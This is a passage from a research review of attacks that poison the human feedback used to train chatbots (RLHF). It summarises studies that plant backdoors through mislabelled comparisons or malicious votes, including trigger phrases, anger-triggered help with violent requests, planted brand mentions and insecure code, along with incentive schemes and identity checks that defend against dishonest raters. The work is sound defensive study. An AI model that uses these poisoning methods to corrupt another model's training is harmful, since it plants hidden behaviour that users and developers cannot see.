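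Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. The attacker can mislabel the answers used to train the reward model but can't control the answers the policy produces later. The reward model can reward a harmful answer to the trigger phrase only after the policy tries one, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that extra poisoned prompts help by giving the policy more chances to do this. The reward models trained with 4% and 5% poisoned data were almost equally corrupt, but only the one at 5% produced a backdoor in the policy, so a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to what the finished chatbot will do.

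The 5% threshold also depended on the setup. An attack at 3% succeeded when the policy trained on the prompts twice, or when the attacker limited the backdoor to a single harmful topic. The experiment assumed that the company uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy, and that nobody checks the labels. Rando and Tramèr did not test any defences. They concluded that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

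### Longer answers and favourable mentions

A rater may have no control over the prompts. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. The attacker wants the chatbot to write longer answers, which cost more because providers commonly charge by length. The researchers reversed 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result.

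The trained model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned model for 73.1% of prompts, and its average answer length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When the researchers picked the labels at random from those that favoured a shorter answer, the model gave longer answers for only 57.1% of prompts. Choosing labels carefully made a large difference, but it required access to the whole dataset, which an ordinary rater wouldn't have.

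The effect on the reward model looks small by comparison. The unpoisoned model scored the longer of two answers higher 41.5% of the time, and the poisoned one 50.2%. The poisoned model therefore favored neither longer nor shorter answers overall on the test pairs, yet the policy's answers grew by about a third. Training amplified a small change in the reward model here, whereas in Rando and Tramèr's experiment a large change often did not carry over to the policy. This is probably because a chatbot already produces answers of many lengths, so training has plenty of longer ones to reinforce, while a chatbot that nearly always refuses harmful requests produces few harmful answers to reinforce.

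Wang and colleagues also tried a simple defence, discarding the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fitted worst. The share of longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, presumably because some of the discarded comparisons had been useful for safety.

An attacker who can write the answers as well as label them has more power. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who plants comparisons in a public dataset that developers download, to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable light. Nobody has yet documented this kind of commercial or political influence in practice.

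The planted comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. The poisoned reward models, which had 3 billion parameters, scored an answer with the planted message higher than the original preferred answer in an average of 80% to 95% of pairs, depending on the dataset and sentiment. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not change.

The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds of best-of-n sampling, using the top-scoring answers from each round as training data for the next. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Favourable mentions spread much more easily than unfavourable ones, and in 10 of the 12 favourable cases they appeared in at least 95% of answers. These attacks would be easy to catch, though, because the chatbot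 would bring up something like a soft drink in almost every conversation.

The attacker could influence the model in two ways, because developers in this experiment used the planted answers as examples for it to imitate before they used the reward model. To test how much the imitation mattered, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers. It seldom picked answers with the planted mentions unless most of the answers already contained them. A developer could therefore gain some protection by taking the examples and the comparisons from different sources, although the researchers did not retrain a model to confirm this.

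### Newer attacks with less data

Later work has lowered some of these thresholds. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who alters 1% or 10% of the comparisons so that the chatbot will help angry users with violent requests. Anger in general, rather than a fixed phrase, is meant to trigger the backdoor, even when the wording never appeared in the training data.

Most of the experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With 1% of the data altered, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests with new angry wording, compared with 23.7% of normal prompts. With 10% altered, these rates were 85.6% and 28.1%.

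The attack was slightly weaker when training went through a reward model, but altering 1% of the data still led a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to give harmful answers to 65.5% of the targeted requests. Rando and Tramèr needed to alter 5%. One difference is that Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had also found that a narrower target needs less poisoned data.

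Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences on a smaller model with 10% of its data altered. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. The best defence reduced this to 53.2%, and the other five left it above 70%. None was designed for this attack, so the test provides little evidence about how well a defence built for it would work.

Published attacks may also use more false labels than necessary. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can only change labels. Its method can take an existing set of malicious labels and find another set that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. A threshold like 5% therefore reflects one attack in one experiment, and a better attack might need fewer false labels.

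### Votes from an ordinary user

All of these attackers had a rating job or a way to put data into the training set. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what someone could do with just a user account. Such a user can write prompts and vote on the answers, but the model writes the answers, so the user has to get it to produce a false claim some of the time and then upvote that claim.

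The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on another model of the same size. They combined 200 malicious votes with 1,800 ordinary ratings from a public dataset. They trained the models with KTO, which uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of comparisons.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
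|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No lasting effect |
| Belief in false financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% of answers |

The multiple-choice results are less alarming than they sound, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between a true statement and a false one. When the researchers simply asked what the animal was, the model gave the answer it had learned earlier, even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them malicious. The false claims appeared in open-ended answers only in a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, where they made up 16% of the answers.

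By contrast, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of cases, leaving out a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to replace what it knows. This fits the contrast between longer answers and harmful ones in the earlier studies. The coding result is the most worrying of the three, because a user who receives a working program may never notice the missing check.

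When the researchers gave the attacker direct access to the training data instead, the same number of malicious examples made the invented animal appear in 93% of open-ended answers. Restricting users to votes on the model's own answers therefore does protect against false facts, though it doesn't stop every attack.

The training method also seems to affect how serious the problem is. When the researchers switched to DPO, the false answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice trials and 5% of open-ended ones. They describe this as comparable to the main result and as evidence that the weakness is not specific to one method. The attack did have some effect under DPO, but 11% is much lower than 51% to 65%.

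The experiment also differs from a commercial chatbot in ways that mostly favour the attacker. One person cast a tenth of all the votes, which nobody could do on a service with millions of users. The training did not filter out suspicious votes or limit the number from each account, and the model learned only from the votes. OpenAI's April 2025 update, by contrast, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward alongside the main one. A company may also train on a small sample of its votes. If it used one in a thousand, a user would have to cast about 200,000 votes to get 200 into the training data. However, an attacker could open many accounts.

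### Does the share matter, or the number?

Hillel and colleagues claim that the attack's success depends mainly on the absolute number of malicious votes, so adding honest ones gives little protection. In their test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time after the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. They say this is because ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and so doesn't counter the false claim.

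Theoretical work suggests instead that the share of false feedback matters. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), Nika and colleagues found that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Rando and Tramèr's results also provide some evidence that the share matters. Two passes through the prompts with 3% poisoned exposed the policy to more poisoned prompts than one pass with 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. This evidence is weak because the second pass repeated the same prompts.

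These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much of the feedback on the attacker's subject is false. If nobody else asks about an invented animal, a million votes on recipes and homework won't counter the attack, and only the number of malicious votes matters. If thousands of people ask about the stock market and vote honestly, the attacker has to compete with them, so a larger service will be harder to influence. The 10,000 ordinary examples came from a general dataset, so the experiment didn't test the effect of honest votes on the attacker's subject.

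### Why the percentages don't compare

A poisoning percentage means little without knowing the size of the dataset, what the attacker could do and how success was defined, all of which differ from study to study.

| Study | Share altered | Approximate number | What the attacker controls | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% | 2,100 | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers when a phrase is present |
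| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 16,500 | Labels, with a view of the whole dataset | Longer answers than an unpoisoned model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6% | 3,500 or 2,000 | Answers and labels | Wanted mentions in at least 10% of answers |
| Dutta and colleagues | 1% | 400 | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers to one kind of user |
| Hillel and colleagues | 10% | 200 | Prompts and votes | More false answers or insecure code |

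The highest percentage in the table corresponds to the smallest number of false examples. Even within one study, the percentage depends on what the researchers divide by. In one of Baumgärtner and colleagues' datasets, the planted data made up 1% of the comparisons but 5.1% of the examples that the model imitated.

Applying these figures to a commercial chatbot adds further uncertainty. The largest model in the table had 13 billion parameters, and the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Wu's larger reward model tolerated more random flips, while Rando and Tramèr found no difference between their two sizes. Companies may also have several people rate the same pair, remove suspicious data or limit each person's influence, but outsiders generally can't check. They also don't know how much of the training relies on human judgement. Some of it uses automatic rules, such as whether a program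 passes its tests, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this kind of training has no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt.

The uncertainty over whether an attack needs a certain share of the ratings or a certain number matters because the two can require very different numbers of people. On a project with 10,000 contractors who do equal amounts of work, each supplies 0.01% of the ratings. If an attack needs 5% of the data, 500 of them would have to work together. If it needs 200 false ratings on a subject that nobody else covers, one contractor could supply them all, provided the company assigned them that subject often enough.

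## Can raters be given reason to report truthfully?

Besides trying to catch false feedback, a company can try to ensure that nobody gains by giving it. Whether this works depends on how the company combines raters' reports and what it pays for them.

Suppose three raters tell a company how many sentences a chatbot's answers should have, and they want 2, 4 and 9. If the company takes the mean, honest reports give 5. The third rater can get 9 by reporting 21, because (2 + 4 + 21) / 3 = 9. If the company takes the median, the result is 4 whether the third rater reports 9, 21 or 1,000. Reporting less than 4 would only move the result further from the 9 they want. The median is strategyproof here, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

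*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares a strategyproof method to a menu. The other raters' reports determine which outcomes a rater can get, and the method picks the one the rater likes best. With the median, reports of 2 and 4 give the third rater a menu from 2 to 4, and an honest report of 9 gets 4, the closest option to 9. With the mean, the third rater can get any number, but would have to report 21 to get 9.

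The median also doesn't reflect how much raters care. If the third rater can't follow short answers, while the other two merely find long ones tedious, the median is still 4.

### Misreporting with comparisons

Raters who choose between two answers can't report a number such as 21, but they can still misreport by clicking on the answer they like less. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters disagree, standard reward model training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

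Suppose five raters compare three answers. Three of them like A best, then B, then C. The other two like B best, then A, then C. If everyone is honest, A has the highest score. But B's supporters can choose C whenever it is compared with A, even though they prefer A, and this lowers A's score enough to put B first.

| What raters do | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
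| B's supporters choose C over A | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| A's supporters also choose C over B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The trick can backfire. If A's supporters copy it, A wins again, and C, which everyone considers the worst answer, finishes ahead of B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport, based on a known result in voting theory about Borda count. They did not test whether raters do misreport.

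Some raters would also have a sympathetic reason to misreport. In an example from the same paper, raters decide whether a chatbot that advises students on applying to college should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 20 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Mentioning it would bring an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of raters will vote against it. Honest comparisons don't show that the minority cares more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons like these, however many it has. A student who needs the information could try to make up for this by misreporting other comparisons.

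### What strategyproofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods, including some designed for raters with different values, are not strategyproof. One of these, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to make the worst-off rater as satisfied as possible. Suppose policy A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while policy B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. With honest reports, the method chooses A. But if the first rater pretends that A is worth nothing, the method switches to B, which that rater prefers.

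Methods that maximise the raters' total reward can fail much more badly. In a simplified version of another of the paper's examples, a household robot can either clean the kitchen or spend the evening flashing its lights and nudging one person's favourite mug forward on the shelf. Nine people value the clean kitchen at 1 each. The tenth doesn't care about the kitchen but values the nudge at 0.1, and nobody cares about the lights. If the tenth person pretends to value the flashing at 10, the robot will flash its lights, and the true total will fall from 9 to 0.1.

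The tenth person could make this claim by always choosing the recording with more flashing. Exaggerating the importance of the mug might not work, because the method limits the weight a rater can give each feature and the mug hardly moves. The lights change a lot, so the same weight on them has a larger effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can cause almost all of the achievable welfare to be lost this way.

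The paper's main negative result is that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

The proof treats RLHF as an election. Each possible policy is a candidate, and each rater is a voter who gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win and voters can have any ranking, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule under which only two candidates can ever win, but such a rule does very badly when everyone prefers a third.

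Suppose the dictator's second choice is the first choice of the other nine voters, who all rank the dictator's favourite last. The favourite then has a total value of about 1, while the second choice would have been worth almost 10.

Picking the dictator by lottery doesn't avoid the limit. Suppose each of ten voters values a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and every other candidate at about 0. Whoever wins the lottery will pick their favourite, which is worth about 1 in total, although the shared second choice is worth almost 10. Gibbard also proved that a strategyproof rule using chance can only be a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed candidates. If there are many candidates, the restricted rules will rarely include the right one.

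These elections are extreme, so the theorem doesn't show that a strategyproof method would usually waste nine-tenths of the welfare. It also covers only methods that must handle any possible preferences and don't use payments. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, discusses how to avoid such results by restricting which preferences people can have or by designing rules or payments that reward honesty.

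### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the possible preferences. They assume that each rater values a behaviour by giving weights to a known list of features and adding up the results. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.)

1. Keep each rater's comparisons separate, and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rater's weights.
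2. Find the range of weights around each estimate that could plausibly explain the same comparisons.
3. For every combination of weights within these ranges, take the median across raters for each feature.
4. Give each policy the lowest score it gets under any of these medians, and choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.

The last step is the pessimistic part. It avoids policies that look good only because of errors in the estimates.

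The 1/k limit doesn't apply to the algorithm because the paper also assumes that a policy can set each feature independently. A chatbot might be able to write formally or informally, whatever the length of its answers. The best policy then sets each feature to one end of its range, and raters can disagree only about which end, so each feature becomes a separate vote between two options. A rater on the winning side already has what they want, and a rater on the losing side can't change the result by exaggerating. The trick with the lights fails because nine of the ten people give the lights a weight of 0, so the median is 0 whatever the tenth person claims.

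The assumption fails if features conflict. A chatbot can't mention every exception to a tax rule and also keep its answer under 50 words. A rater who cares mainly about brevity might then gain by pretending to dislike exceptions.

Even with independent features, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is

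κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each rater, and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain. The loss of welfare compared with the best policy is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where k is again the number of raters, and the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term. But to stop the second term from growing, each rater would have to make 16 times as many comparisons, which is 64 times as many in total.

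The second bound also relies on the median weight being close to the average. In the Pell Grant example, the average is +3.2 and the median is −1, so a median rule would leave out the grant no matter how many students took part. The algorithm also can't use anonymous feedback, because the company must know who made each comparison.

### Does ordinary training already reward honesty?

Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic about standard RLHF. In their model, the finished system chooses randomly, with Bradley-Terry probabilities, between the same kinds of paired options the raters saw. They prove that pooling everyone's comparisons has the same overall effect on each person's welfare as drawing a rater at random for each question and following their choice. A rater's answer then matters only if they are drawn, in which case they would want it to be honest. Standard RLHF is therefore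 strategyproof in this model if raters always choose the option they prefer, and approximately so if their choices are nearly always consistent.

This differs from the Borda result because the two analyses make different assumptions about how the company uses the reward model. In the example with five raters, the company keeps only the answer with the highest score, so B's supporters lose nothing by choosing C over A. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, choosing C over A makes the system itself more likely to choose C over A, which B's supporters don't want. A chatbot trained heavily to maximise its reward is probably closer to the first case, because it rarely gives low-scoring answers.

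The lottery between raters can also pick the option that produces less welfare. If most people weakly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the other, the lottery usually picks the majority's option, as in the Pell Grant example. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare.

They then calculated the loss on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found that it was limited in all four. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. This is better evidence about typical losses than a worst-case theorem, but it depends on a simple model of each person's preferences, with 15 features for the chatbot answers. The calculation also assumed the recorded choices were honest, so it shows the loss from using the method but not whether people would try to manipulate it.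 In the chatbot data, both standard RLHF and the lottery left some people worse off than choosing answers at random would have.

A company could also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method under which a group does best to name its true first choice. The group may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking, but the paper proves a limit on how much it can gain.

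Another option is to train the aggregation rule and penalise it for "regret", the most that anyone could gain by misreporting. An and Du (2026) review this approach in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* and note that researchers have developed it mainly for auctions. They warn that the search for profitable lies during training can miss the best one, so a rule that looks safe may later fail against someone who finds a better lie.

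### Charging for influence

Payments can bring out how much people care, which comparisons alone can't do. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Participants report how much each outcome is worth to them in money, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays for the loss they have caused the others:

payment = (best total the others could have had without this person) − (total the others get now)

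The person who pretended to care about flashing lights would have to pay 9, because the other nine people lose a clean kitchen worth 9 to them, and nobody would pay that for a benefit of 0.1. But a student who needed the grant information, in a group with nine others who each lose 1, would pay 9 for something worth 20. Honesty is the best strategy because each participant ends up with their own value plus everyone else's, minus an amount they can't affect, so they want the mechanism to maximise the true total.

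In this example the student with the least money has to pay. Someone who can't afford 9 will report a lower value however much they need the information. Participants can also collude. If two people each claim that the lights are worth 10, neither report changes the outcome on its own, so neither person pays anything.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Sun and colleagues for VCG-style payments in training language models, where the participants supply reward models. The scheme seems better suited to organisations that share a model than to contractors, who expect a company to pay them for their opinions.

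Hao and Duan (2024) suggest changing raters' influence over time instead. If a company could later find out which answers were good, it could give more weight to the raters who recommended them, so a rater who wanted influence next month would have a reason to be honest today. This works only if the company does eventually find out, and it would do little to stop a rater who builds up a good record on ordinary questions and then lies about the one that matters to them.

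### Peer prediction

Often nobody can check whether a rating is right. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues described in 2005, avoids the need to check by paying raters according to how well their ratings predict another rater's.

Paying two raters whenever they agree would give them a reason to lie. Suppose 80% of honest ratings of a chatbot's answers are thumbs-up. If one rater likes an answer, a second rater has an 85% chance of liking it too. If the first rater dislikes it, the chance is still 60%, so the first rater is more likely to be paid for a thumbs-up than for an honest thumbs-down.

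Peer prediction uses these probabilities to set the payment, for example with a logarithmic formula:

payment in dollars = 2 + ln P(second rater's rating, given the first rater's rating)

| First rater's rating | Payment if the second gives a thumbs-up | Payment if the second gives a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | $1.84 | $0.10 |
| Thumbs-down | $1.49 | $1.08 |

A rater who dislikes the answer can expect to earn 0.6 × 1.49 + 0.4 × 1.08 = $1.33 for an honest thumbs-down and 0.6 × 1.84 + 0.4 × 0.10 = $1.14 for a dishonest thumbs-up. A rater who likes it can expect $1.58 for honesty and $1.43 for lying. Honesty earns more because the logarithmic rule pays the most on average when the probabilities are correct, and only an honest rating leads to the correct ones.

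The calculation assumes that the second rater is honest and that raters and the company agree on the probabilities. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models instead of human raters, calls this agreement unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can take the place of shared beliefs. A company with thousands of raters might have such a pool, although raters who share instructions and habits may be less diverse than expected for a group that size.

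### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Another weakness of the scheme is that raters earn more if they all give a thumbs-up every time without reading anything. Each would earn $1.84 per rating, while honest raters would earn $1.53 on average. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because no rater can do better by changing their own behaviour alone. A lone thumbs-down would pay $1.49.

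One solution is to compare ratings of different answers as well. The company pays raters for how often they agree on the same answer, minus how often one rater's rating of that answer matches the other's rating of an unrelated answer. Raters who always give a thumbs-up agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. The honest raters in the example agree on 76% of shared answers and 68% of unrelated ones, so their average score is 0.08. Lying also lowers a rater's expected score. Someone who dislikes an answer can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for a thumbs-down, and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for a thumbs-up.

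The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks raters for their own opinion and for a forecast of how many others will share it. A rater who gives answer j scores

ln(x_j / y_j) + α Σ x_k ln(f_k / x_k)

where x_k is the share of raters who give answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share, f_k is the rater's own forecast, and α is a positive number that sets how much the forecast counts. The first part of the formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second part penalises inaccurate forecasts and is zero for a perfect one.

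Suppose 30% of raters call an answer misleading, while the mean forecast was 20%. Each of them scores ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41 on the first part. The other 70% call the answer fine, which is less than the forecast of 80%, so they each score ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13. With α equal to 1, a rater who forecast that 25% would call it misleading would lose 0.006 for the error, and one who forecast 10% would lose 0.15.

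Raters don't know beforehand which rating will be more common than forecast, but people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the answer misleading will usually expect this view to be more common than other people do, so reporting it gives them the best chance of a high score. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires many raters with the same beliefs before they read the answer. If everyone says "fine" and forecasts that everyone will, they all score zero, compared with an average of 0.03 for the first part of the score in the honest example.

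Neither solution solves the problem of raters who all use the same shortcut. If they give a thumbs-up to every answer above a certain length, and half of the answers are that long, they will agree on every shared answer and on half of the unrelated ones. Their average score under the first solution would be 0.5, compared with 0.08 for honest raters. Contractors who all use the same chatbot's verdicts would score well for the same reason. Peer prediction rewards whatever the raters have in common, so it can make a shared bias worse.

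### Bonuses in practice

Companies often prefer to give a simple bonus to any rater whose score reaches a threshold, which can undo the guarantee. In the logarithmic scheme, suppose a rater gets a bonus only if the formula gives at least $1.50. A rater who honestly reports a thumbs-down never gets the bonus, but one who dishonestly reports a thumbs-up gets it 60% of the time.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing peer prediction mechanism naturally avoids this problem without strong assumptions. They propose a stricter standard, under which honest raters must have at least as good a chance as dishonest ones of passing any threshold. Their mechanism meets this standard for questions with two possible answers, so it could suit preference comparisons. However, the guarantee covers only the payments, not what a rater might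 gain from changing the model.

Recent work on paying preference raters has used simpler bonuses. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants, and promised a bonus to anyone who answered every gold question correctly. Half of the participants got real comparisons as gold questions, chosen because a reward model was more than 99.99% certain of the answer. The other half got "instructed" gold questions. Passing the real ones better predicted who would do well on the remaining comparisons.

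Both halves could earn the bonus, so this result doesn't show whether the money made anyone more careful. The experiment used only seven ordinary comparisons, and someone clicking at random would pass two gold questions a quarter of the time. Raters also earned the bonus by agreeing with a reward model on the gold questions. This is probably harmless when the answer is obvious, but on harder questions it would discourage raters from correcting the model.

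*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses bonuses that depend on whether raters are consistent with themselves. The paper attributes poor ratings to exhaustion and lack of expertise, without assuming bad intentions. Such bonuses make sense for raters like these, but they would also reward someone who consistently picked the longer or the worse answer.

None of these bonuses would do much to deter a rater who wants to change the model. In the peer prediction example, a rater loses less than 20 cents for each false rating, so the hotel owner who needed 300 false comparisons would lose less than $60 in pay.

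### Do raters know enough to misreport strategically?

Most raters probably know too little to use the more elaborate tricks. In the Borda example, B's supporters could put B first only if they knew that A was the main rival, that C had no chance, and that A's supporters would be honest. A contractor who sees a few pairs of answers at a time knows none of this, and usually doesn't know how the company combines the ratings either. On a large project, a single rating also rarely makes a difference. For most contractors, saying what they think is the easiest option and as good as any other.

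But other ways of misreporting require very little knowledge. Someone who wants longer answers can always vote for the longer one, and a user who dislikes a topic can give a thumbs-down whenever it comes up. The contractor who said they chose the worst answer on purpose didn't need to know any voting theory. Organised groups may know much more. A rival developer that trains its own chatbots would understand the standard methods and could pay people to carry out a plan.

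Raters can also learn that exaggeration works if they see the robot change after a few exaggerated choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends collecting preferences during training and showing raters what the current policy does, so that they have accurate beliefs about its abilities. The paper notes that this may also show raters how their preferences influence the policy.

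Siththaranjan, Kleine Buening, Wojtowicz and their colleagues all analyse what raters could gain by misreporting, but they did not observe raters trying it, so how common it is remains an open question.

A strategyproof method would make the question less important, because raters would have no strategy to work out. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that under their lottery, honesty is safe even for people who don't know how much weight each rater has, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports. Raters would still have to believe this, since someone who wrongly suspects that the company averages the reports might exaggerate anyway.

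A company could test whether ignorance of its aggregation rule keeps raters honest by explaining the rule to a randomly chosen half of them and giving everyone the same comparisons. If the informed half chose noticeably differently, especially on subjects where they had something to gain, ignorance had probably been keeping them honest. If the two halves chose alike, the company would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a strategyproof method, at least for its paid raters. It would learn little about outsiders who open accounts to influence the model.

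## How can one check who or what is giving the feedback?

Rewarding honesty works only if the company knows who is giving the feedback. Under the pessimistic median, for example, one person with ten accounts counts as ten raters.

A company can ask four separate questions about a rater, and passing one check says little about the others.

| Question | Usual checks | Who can still pass |
|---|---|---|
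| Is this a person? | Tests that tell people from programs | Someone using another person's account |
| Is it the person the company hired? | Identity, background and account checks | Someone who can't do the job |
| Are they competent? | Qualification tests, gold questions | A capable person who lets a chatbot do the work |
| Did they do this task themselves? | Monitoring software, second review | A saboteur who does all their own work |

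The contractors who lost their jobs for using AI on OpenAI projects were presumably real people with real expertise, so only a check on the last question could have caught them.

### People, programs and borrowed accounts

Much of the evidence on this question comes from online surveys, which, like feedback collection, pay strangers for their opinions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested a program that used a language model to answer surveys as an invented person. Thubron reports in *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls* that the program passed 99.8% of more than 43,000 checks. It could complete a survey for as little as five cents, while people usually earn about $1.50. The test shows that someone could fake survey answers this way, but it didn't measure how many people do.

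Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's paper and two follow-ups overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's writers works for the recruitment website Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. They put 12 tests for AI into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to respondents on seven online platforms. Some tests were useless because many real people failed them, and others because nearly all the agents passed. Five tests worked well, and only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of them, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's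 Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

These figures may include people who broke the rules without handing the survey to an agent, and the tests can miss people who only get a chatbot's help with their own answers. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found little AI use so far, though two of its authors work for Prolific. This fits the low rate that Zhang's team found on Prolific, but the MTurk result is a reason not to generalise to other platforms.

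The tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen them, unless a person helped the agent. They never caught an agent built by someone with full knowledge of them, but that agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. This should deter people who only want the money, but someone trying to change a chatbot's answers might be willing to pay it.

The person using an account may not be the person who opened it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker numbers. Litman also found that some apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English.

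Checking identities against an official list can catch false names, but it also excludes real people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of removing bogus respondents from a survey of 11,114 US adults. Removing them generally improved the data, but matching names to a national voter file increased error because it also removed valid respondents. Honest respondents may not be registered to vote or may not want to give their names. If such people tend to have different opinions from other respondents, removing them biases the results.

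### The arithmetic of gold questions

A qualification test checks a rater's competence before the job starts. During the job, the company checks it with gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the real tasks. If a rater is right with probability p each time, the chance of getting n in a row right is pⁿ. On a choice between two answers, someone who guesses gets five in a row right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while a careful rater who is right 90% of the time does so only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

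The table also includes a rater who answers half the questions carefully and guesses on the rest, and so is right 70% of the time.

| Rater | Gets 5 out of 5 | Gets at least 4 out of 5 | Gets at least 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| Guesses half the time | 17% | 53% | 42% |
| Always careful | 59% | 92% | 99% |

Suppose 900 careful people and 100 guessers apply for a job. Requiring five correct answers out of five rejects about 97 of the guessers but also about 369 of the careful people, so about four in five of the rejected applicants are careful. Requiring 15 out of 20 rejects about 98 guessers and only 10 careful people.

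The longer, 20-question test costs more because the company pays for answers it already knows. It also takes longer to finish during the job. If one comparison in ten is a gold question, a guesser will have rated 180 real pairs by the end of the test, and the company would need to discard those ratings. Even 20 questions often fail to catch a rater who guesses half the time, which is probably more common than guessing every time.

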